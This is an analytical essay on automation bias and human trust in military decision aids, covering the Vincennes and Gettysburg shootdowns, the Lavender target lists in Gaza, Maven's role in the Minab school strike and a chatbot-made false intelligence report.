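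Expectation seems to better explain why the crew made several errors in the same direction, while the display and the captain's organisation of the room better explain why those errors went uncorrected. On the voyage to the Gulf, the captain had made his best air-defence officer his personal adviser and radio talker. This left a less experienced officer, qualified only through on-the-job training, as anti-air warfare coordinator. Crist concluded that the change removed a check on the information reaching the captain, though he thought the captain could not reasonably have foreseen this.

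*Machine Failing* examines how the Navy developed the system, and includes the *Vincennes* among accidents in which software decisions made long before the crews took over set them up to fail. The altitude display fits that argument, because a crew could not have added a trend marker during a fight. But the argument doesn't explain why an officer did not look at the correct altitude when it was displayed in front of him.

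### What the Navy changed

Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. No one was disciplined. Psychological testing treats the error as a weakness of particular people, although the investigation had found that a whole team shared the same belief. Crist more usefully suggested that the Navy measure how well people performed under peak stress in battle simulations.

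The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which began in 1990, investigated both explanations. Its researchers designed an experimental display that showed how a contact's altitude and speed had changed and set out the evidence for and against its being a threat. They also studied how to train teams to pass on information without being asked and to correct each other's mistakes. On the *Vincennes*, such a display would have shown the contact's altitude rising while the petty officer was reporting a dive, and the training would have had to make someone willing to point out the contradiction.

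### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornet

Early on 22 December 2024, the *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Both aviators ejected and survived, one with minor injuries (Fortune, 2024). The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet about a minute behind the first. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

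The ship's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The threat was plausible because the carrier's group had shot down two such missiles and two attack drones, according to the Navy's summary quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The group had also just carried out its first strike on Houthi positions. Its own aircraft were returning to the carrier from that strike, so friendly jets and possible missiles were approaching at the same time.

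The investigation found faults in most of the systems that could have told them apart:

- The cruiser's IFF failed intermittently, sometimes showing out-of-date information or failing to match replies to the right tracks.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was "noticeably degraded" and had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the coverage of its main radar until shortly before the shots.
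- The radar aircraft overhead also had problems with its radar.

According to The War Zone, the people on watch didn't know that the IFF was not working. The Tornado's fault was in the aircraft, but this one was in the ship, so it could affect every friendly aircraft. Suppose that one missile approaches for every ten friendly jets, and that a working IFF gets replies from 95 percent of the jets and none from missiles. A contact that doesn't reply then has a 67 percent chance of being a missile. If a fault makes the ship lose half of the replies, that chance falls to 16 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still assume 67 percent, however carefully it reasons.

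The published findings show that the *Gettysburg*'s crew lacked information they needed to judge how far to rely on the IFF. The ship had been having IFF problems for some time, but nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command. The findings don't show that the crew trusted the IFF too much, since they contain no measurement of anyone's trust and no statement that a missing reply decided the matter.

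Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps in the minutes before the shootdown, and says commanders recognised the danger too late to prevent it. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The War Zone doesn't say who made those calls, or how many seconds the captain had to decide. The Navy removed the names of those responsible from the report.

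The *Gettysburg* investigation blamed the ship's captain more severely than the 1988 investigation had blamed the captain of the *Vincennes*. It found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". It also found that he had lost track of the situation, his team could not help him recover, and action at several levels could have prevented the shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group, and "forceful backup", which means crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake.

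The *Gettysburg* had been with the carrier's group for only seven of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser and the group spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart over their whole deployment together. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning the strike the jets were returning from. A crew that knew when and where to expect the jets would have needed the IFF less.

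The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, and that the IFF problem affected other ships too. It has also introduced 15 training initiatives. Repairing the IFF makes the absence of a friendly reply more informative again, but future crews will still need to know when the IFF has stopped working.

### Do the Army and the Navy rely on automation differently?

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. They argue that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. They describe the Army's approach to Patriot as a bias towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as a bias towards the human.

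The shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 fit this contrast only partly. In 2003, Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to trust their system, followed wrong labels. In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* believed each other instead of correct data, which CSET researchers describe as "bias against the automation". That phrase implies that the crew distrusted the machine, but the adviser never looked at the altitude figure, and the crew readily accepted the IFF reading that suggested an F-14. They seem to have favoured familiar colleagues and evidence that fitted their expectations, whether or not it came from a machine.

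Patriot and Aegis also differed in ways unrelated to doctrine. Patriot's software classified contacts as missiles, so its crews had a machine's label to accept or reject. On the *Vincennes*, people supplied both the "assumed enemy" and the F-14 labels. A ship's captain also usually has more sensors and more people to consult than two operators in a van. The battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated, so its crew could hardly have favoured human judgement even if the Army had taught them to.

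The *Gettysburg* complicates the comparison further. Its crew mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot crews had, but they served in the Navy, which supposedly favours human judgement. Investigators blamed training and teamwork, which supports Kahn and colleagues' point that organisations shape how people use automation. They found no sign that a Navy-wide attitude towards automation was protective or harmful.

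A few accidents can't show whether doctrine explains the difference between Army and Navy crews. A better test would put both in the same simulator, with the same displays and the same mix of correct and false labels. If doctrine is the explanation, Army crews should follow more of the false labels and Navy crews should reject more of the correct ones. Giving some crews the other service's training would then show whether training caused the difference.

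## The Lavender target lists in Gaza

The US Army trained its Patriot crews to trust their system. According to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli military went further in Gaza and told its staff to treat a decision aid's output as an order. Abraham (2024) reported their account in *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The officers said they had used AI to find people to attack after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. The Israeli military rejects their claims.

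### What the officers said

The officers said that in earlier wars in Gaza, the military attacked only senior commanders in their homes, and only after a lengthy check of the evidence against each one. After 7 October it decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing in their homes, including thousands of junior fighters whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked. The military used a system called Lavender to find them.

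According to Abraham, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, "B.", said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold.

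About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people and found that Lavender had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The military then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. For junior suspects, B. said, he spent about 20 seconds confirming, usually by voice, that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He described himself as only "a stamp of approval". The strike could then go ahead, subject to a check on how many civilians it might kill. Two officers said that the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect.

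The officers' accounts differ about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two. But Lavender's lists were reportedly approved about two weeks into the war, and another officer said the military began tracking everyone on them a few weeks after that. It is therefore unclear how many strikes followed a 20-second review.

### What the military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

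*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes three stages of human decision. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering legal, humanitarian and military advice. The commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for each strike. The IDF says that it regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data, and that nobody may identify a person as a target solely because the database includes them. It argues that such tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

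The military repeated much of this in October 2026, in its response to *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. The response also covered civilian casualties and checks after strikes, according to Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

| | Officers' account | Military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people by their likeness to known militants | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
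| What a listing meant | Staff had to treat it as an order | It could never be the sole basis for a target |
| Review of junior suspects | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was a man | Independent examination by an analyst, then an officer's approval |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 | A separate assessment for each strike, with no automatic allowance |
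| Check after the strike | None for junior suspects | The military assesses results, including civilian harm |

### What outsiders can confirm

The military and the officers agree that Lavender exists, that it holds information about suspected militants, and that people approved the strikes. Some of their remaining disagreement may arise because the military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did.

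But whether Lavender predicted who was a militant is a question of fact. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data-science centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. This is strong evidence that the military had built a tool of the kind the officers describe, though he did not call the machine Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test the published claims without access to the military's systems.

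Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the organisation cautioned that it could not fully establish what data went into Lavender. The article also notes that no independent party has audited the reported 10 percent error rate.

Evidence published in 2026 adds more about the rules for strikes than about the 20-second review. The film *NAZA* draws on 24 anonymous military insiders. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film contains no independent verification, that its interviewees talk about different subjects, and that it reuses Abraham's earlier reporting. The film is therefore only partly independent of the 2024 article. In an interview reported in The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’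 director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham replied that the film-makers had verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed, and that editors at the Guardian, which co-produced the film, had seen the raw material.

*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports a separate investigation that drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It traced the looser rules to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, which let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters at the risk of killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. The figure of 20 civilians therefore has support beyond Abraham's sources, but the evidence for the 20-second review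 is still mainly their accounts.

Deaths in Gaza can't show how accurate Lavender was. Israeli military officials have estimated that the war killed two to three civilians for every militant, according to The Times of Israel. Even if the list had no errors, bombing the people on it at home with their families could result in that ratio.

### Why the review took 20 seconds

The officers could usually have taken longer to check a target than a Patriot crew can when a missile may be about to hit it. By their account, the people on Lavender's lists were mostly at home, usually at night. One officer described a target the military located at 8 p.m. and bombed at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved with his family, and the strike hit a building that held two other families with children. Someone could have used those seven hours to check both where he was and whether he belonged on the list.

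The military's demand for targets determined how fast they were produced. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to produce more, and that the unit lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical essay, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

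The military could have reviewed each person for longer by shortening the list, adding staff or slowing the campaign. Reviewing 1,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. Reviewing them for half an hour each takes 500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in one ten-hour day. The same analysts would need 37 such days to review all 37,000 people on the list.

In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, Neustein (2026) defends the reliance on automation as a result of the war's circumstances. According to a summary in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* ("Who chooses the targets in Gaza?"), she argues that Israel had hostages to recover, several other fronts to watch, and allies pressing it to finish quickly. She also argues that checking everything by hand might have pushed the military towards less precise methods. One of Abraham's sources similarly said that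 in war there is no time to investigate every target.

These pressures are real, and a junior fighter whom the military leaves alone may later kill a soldier. But they affected the whole campaign over weeks, whereas an incoming missile limits the time for a single decision. Commanders could pursue many targets with little review or fewer targets with more. If the officers are right, the military chose more targets, and that choice set the speed at which individual reviewers had to work.

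### One accuracy figure for a changing list

For *performance*, the officers had one figure, 90 percent, and it is unclear what it measured. Abraham first describes it as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later says that the other 10 percent were not members of the military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could count as correct on the first description and as an error on the second. Sampling error was a smaller problem, since a random sample of 300 would put the true rate between about 86 and 93 percent.

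The figure also applied only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. Suppose 20,000 people score above a threshold and 90 percent of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds 10,000 people, of whom 60 percent are militants, so accuracy for the whole list falls to 80 percent. An officer who still believes the 90 percent figure trusts the list too much, especially the new names. The scores might have helped reviewers tell strong cases from weak ones, but a rule that treats everyone above the threshold alike discards that information.

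If the military did stop checking the results of strikes on junior suspects, it could not later use errors in those strikes to correct its estimate of Lavender's error rate. The military says that its assessments led it to review hundreds of incidents, but that doesn't show whether it ever used the assessments to update the estimate.

Reviewers could see little of the process. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026 that draws on journalists' reports. In an interview, *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), Rehak says Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts from a few confirmed militants and ranks everyone else by statistical similarity to them. Training data of this kind contain no confirmed civilians, so they can't directly show how often the software mistakes a civilian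 for a militant.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A book by the commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit, which describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, lists frequent changes of phone or address as possible signs of militancy, but civilians displaced by war also change both. The reported procedure did not require anyone to find out why the software had marked a person. A reviewer who knew that the reason was a phone number could have asked who was using the phone now.

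The definition of a target determined the system's *purpose*. A source who had worked with the data-science team said that the team trained Lavender partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. B. said that the military at times defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and that the software then selected many police and civil defence workers. Software can apply such a definition accurately and still select people whom a reviewer would not consider militants. Another reason for doubt is that the military describes Lavender as a tool to help analysts find relevant intelligence. If that is its purpose, the military did not intend its output to be treated as an order.

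### What a reviewer could catch

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for Gaza. Suppose that a list of 1,000 people wrongly includes 100, and that a quick review catches one in five of these errors without rejecting anyone correctly listed. The review removes 20 people and approves 980, of whom 80 are wrongly listed. The share of correct names rises from 90 percent to just under 92 percent. A review that caught four in five errors would leave 20 wrongly listed people.

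According to B., the check could catch an error only if the voice was a woman's. He said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would have missed all of these mistakes.

A voice is at least new evidence, because it comes from the person using the phone now. Much of the other evidence a reviewer could read in 20 seconds, such as calls to known militants or membership of a chat group, may already be part of the score. Counting it again would repeat the mistake of counting a missing IFF reply twice.

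A better short check would use a second source to look for the most common error. If an analyst had already confirmed the current user of each phone, a reviewer could compare that name with the listed one in a few seconds. A reviewer might also search a list of civil defence staff. But someone has to prepare such records in advance, and they go out of date when people are displaced. Judging whether a man fights for Hamas would usually take much longer.

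Even three minutes may not be enough to check a risk score. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional example based on current technology, an analyst has three minutes to review a man's score. He can see the man's contacts and movements and read machine translations of his posts, but he can't verify the translations, and he confirms the score before going through all the evidence.

Better identification would also have prevented only some civilian deaths. If each of the 980 approved strikes killed its target and two bystanders, 2,040 civilians would die, counting the 80 wrongly listed people as civilians. A perfect review would stop the 80 mistaken strikes and save 240 of those civilians, or about 12 percent. The other 1,800 deaths would depend on where and how the military chose to attack correctly identified targets.

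### Was it over-reliance?

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, discusses Lavender as part of a wider problem of automation bias and suggests that over-reliance on AI may have contributed to civilian deaths in Gaza. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch instead stresses, in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, that how the military uses these systems is a matter of "human decisions".

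Approving any of the 80 wrongly listed people is over-reliance by definition. The term suggests that the reviewer misjudged the aid, but on the officers' account he may not have. He could have known that one name in ten was wrong, distrusted the list, and approved it anyway because he was instructed to. More training in scepticism would then have changed little unless he also had the authority and time to reject names. One source said that the protocol was to go ahead because the results were "statistically" fine. On that account, the organisation knew of an error rate and accepted it. The main question is whether it was entitled to do so, and calibrating reviewers' trust can't settle that.

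Superiors set the policy, but individual trust still played some part. Some subordinates agreed with the policy and extended it. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

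The military's account would lead to a different diagnosis. If its directives required an independent examination and reviewers skipped it, the reviewers over-relied on Lavender in the ordinary sense and their supervisors failed to stop them. The military also says that the interviewees in *NAZA* mostly saw only the early stages of planning, so a later stage might have caught errors that a quick review missed. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* reports the Guardian's reply that some interviewees had taken part in final authorisations. B. mentioned a later stage, but he said it assessed the expected harm to civilians, not whether the target was a militant.

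The orders that governed the reviews, and records of how often and why each stage rejected a name, would be much better evidence of which account is right than a measure of the reviewers' trust, which would not settle the question.

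## The Maven system in the 2026 Iran war

The Israeli officers said that the people who approved Lavender's targets knew about one name in ten was wrong. By contrast, some of the staff who prepared the first US strikes on Iran in 2026 were reportedly wrong to expect the Maven Smart System, a targeting aid, to warn them if the intelligence about a target was out of date. Its maker says it was not responsible for finding such faults. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. US records still listed the site as a military facility.

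Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike range from more than 150 to at least 168. Minab's prosecutor announced in April that 156 people had died, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) put the toll at more than 165, and Bloomberg counts more than 150, including at least 123 children.

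The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. Most of what outsiders know about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose investigation appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In a later Bloomberg story, carried by the Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, sources said top officials intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. On 22 November the Russian outlet 72news, relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the cause of the strike was still officially unexplained and put the toll at more than 170.

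### What Maven does

Palantir, an American software company, makes Maven. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images and surveillance, into one picture for planners and commanders. It also generated and ranked targets during the Iran campaign, according to a Washington Post report that The New Indian Express cites. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

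US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, including judging how well each one served the operation's aims. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds, citing earlier press reports, that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has published how many suggestions staff rejected or how many targets came from elsewhere, so the similar totals don't show that staff accepted nearly every suggestion.

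Maven operates in the middle of the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from the first intelligence about a target to the launch of a weapon. Intelligence analysts supply the initial information. Imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders traditionally review the target before a crew fires.

### How a school stayed on record as a military site

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once belonged to the base. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school apparently had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

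NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is odd, because imagery of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building in too little detail for anyone to recognise a school. In the second case, a newer picture might not have helped unless someone examined it more closely or compared it with an older one.

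At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the main database from which the military develops targets. According to The Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

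Staff had little time to find the error. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

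Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and it did not review the Minab site. The officials blamed the lack of a review partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. They cover which civilians live or work around a target, so a review might have led someone to ask what the building was used for. The officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about this site.

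These failures would have been dangerous even without AI. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Trusting Maven to find old data

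Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence that staff had assembled about a potential target. The officials did not know why.

If their account is right, these staff were miscalibrated about Maven's purpose and process, two of Lee and See's three bases of trust. They were wrong about purpose because they thought Maven was meant to check the intelligence. They were wrong about process because they thought the software tested a site's classification, when it apparently used the classification without testing it. Similarly, someone who relies on a spell-checker to catch the wrong buyer's name in a contract has misunderstood what it does, even if it has never missed a misspelling.

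Maven's performance could have encouraged the mistake. Staff who watched it assemble in minutes a list that used to take hours had good evidence of its speed, but no comparable evidence that it could find errors in the underlying records. With high functional specificity, their trust in its speed would not have extended to its ability to find errors. But people could reasonably suppose that software with more than 150 data inputs would detect a conflict between two of them.

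Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. That seems likely, since some analysts may never read the contract. Palantir's denial may therefore describe its obligations fairly, but it does not show that users knew about the limitation.

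The false belief would have been hard to correct through experience, because Maven would have shown no warning whether a record was sound or stale. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed sites are wrongly classified, and that a working check would flag 18 of the 20 and none of the others. An unflagged site would then have about a 1 in 490 chance of being wrongly classified. Without the check, the chance is 1 in 50, so staff who mistakenly believe the check exists underestimate the danger about tenfold.

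Software might need only the date of the image or the last review to find stale records. But analysts had reviewed the Minab building several times, and if those reviews put a recent date on an old classification, a simple date check could have passed it. Software can find an inconsistency only if it has a second source that conflicts with the first. Maven could have used the analyst's note from 2019 only if it had access to the separate tool that held it.

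The evidence that this belief contributed to the strike is limited. Bloomberg's sources said that "some" personnel held it, but not whether those people handled the Minab site or would have checked it themselves if they had known Maven wouldn't. Military officials might also prefer to put some of the blame on the software, and Palantir has a commercial reason to reject it. The unpublished report may settle some of this, particularly if investigators asked each reviewer what they thought Maven had checked.

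### Did Maven choose the school?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives reasons to doubt that AI selected the target. His sources, including former military officials, said the site would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that people select in advance. It probably came from a list the military had compiled over decades. The Pentagon's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, and the military doesn't need help finding a base that has been on its list for years.

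The same sources said that people would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything unusual, they would normally have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. It isn't clear whether anyone requested one. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings and an internet search could have revealed it.

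His article came out in March, six months before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, but the two are mostly compatible. In Bloomberg's account, someone entered the site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it later emerged as a recommended target for the first day. So people could have put the school on the original list and Maven could have ranked it higher. Neither account shows that the software found the building on its own or mistook a picture of a school for a barracks.

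If Maven only ranked the site, its ranking may have been correct for the record it received, because an IRGC naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz fitted the aims of the operation. Staff could then have examined the ranking carefully, agreed with every step, and still approved an attack on a school. To catch the error, they had to question the site's classification, and they would have had less reason to do that if they believed Maven had already checked it.

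### How trust passes along a chain of people

The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that confidence in the site's military classification remained high as the target passed from one group of reviewers to the next. A lawyer who receives a target file normally trusts the imagery specialist, who trusts the analyst who wrote the record. They have good reason to, because nobody could approve 1,000 targets in a few days while repeating everyone else's work. The captain of the *Vincennes* and his adviser had similar reasons to trust each other's reports.

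A later reviewer may mistake each approval for a separate piece of evidence. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 sites are wrongly classified. If five people check every site independently, and each finds half of the remaining errors, fewer than one of the 20 will get through on average. A commander who assumes the checks work this way would put the chance of error at any approved site at about 1 in 1,600. But if all five consult only the database, and the evidence of the errors is stored elsewhere, all 20 errors get through and the true chance is still 1 in 50.

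A sixth reviewer using the same database would make the commander more confident without making the target list more accurate. It would be better to require one reviewer to use a different source, such as a recent image, a map or a business directory. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Maven programme, also points to a shortage of people. He told reporters that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the posts. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

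Time pressure explains less here than it does for a missile crew. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing" as haste under attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. Buildings don't move, so Centcom could have struck the less certain targets a day later. Waiting would have made it harder to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, as planners wanted, but the more than 1,000 targets were probably not all equally urgent.

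### Software that re-checks the intelligence

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven some of the ability staff had wrongly assumed it already had. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. They had already caught some anomalies.

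Centcom also changed its own procedures. 72news, relaying a Bloomberg report of 22 September, says the command added public data sources on where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven. It also says AI will now use additional data to check what a building is for. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* likewise describes tighter procedures and wider use of AI to verify intelligence. Some officials and experts privately warned that the risk of another such strike was still high.

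False alarms from a machine check on targets do much less harm than those from an aid that labels aircraft hostile. When the check wrongly flags a sound target, an analyst loses some time and a strike may be late. Engineers can therefore set it to flag sites on fairly weak evidence. Suppose it flags 16 of the 20 wrong sites and 5 percent of the 980 correct ones. Only 16 of its 65 flags, about a quarter, would be right, but ten analysts, each spending half an hour per flag, could examine all 65 in less than four hours.

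How much safer the list becomes depends on how people treat the sites the machine doesn't flag. Say human reviewers alone would find 15 of the 20 errors and leave 5. If the machine finds 80 percent of the errors and people keep checking as well as before, only about 1 gets through. If people stop checking because the machine now does it, 4 get through, only one fewer than before the upgrade. The upgrade also makes the old belief partly true, so staff have more reason to check less carefully.

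Staff need to know how many planted errors the new check finds in a test and which kinds it misses. It reportedly caught "some anomalies," but staff can't tell from that how many it missed. Centcom could insert known schools and clinics into a practice list under false military labels and count how many the software flags. The list would also have to include sites with little public information, where the check will be weakest because it relies on business listings and online maps.

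### A chatbot's error in a standard report

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation. CNN first reported the incident in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). A source told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false".

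Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* summarizes CNN's account of the error. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

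According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was really carrying. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that the chatbot is also unknown. It could have been a commercial or government product.

People use a report's standard format to judge what they are reading, which in Lee and See's terms is trust by category. An officer who sees the usual headings and phrasing may give the report the trust that earlier reports of that kind have earned, though people wrote most of those without a chatbot. A report can follow the format without disclosing that a machine made the central inference. AI also removes a clue that readers used to have. Hurried or confused analysts tended to write hurried or confused reports, but a language model can give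 any conclusion the same tidy form.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but nobody has reported what the analyst checked, and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew the interpretation was wrong. The term fits later readers less well. If they did not know that a chatbot was involved, they were trusting a colleague and an institution, and would not have known to apply lessons from a course on the weaknesses of AI to this document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to explain where their information came from. She said AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

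A "prepared with AI" label would help a little, but it may soon appear on almost everything. The Pentagon said more than 1.3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil service within five months. A report would be more informative if it separated the manifest's contents from the chatbot's inferences and linked each claim to its source. Experts told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

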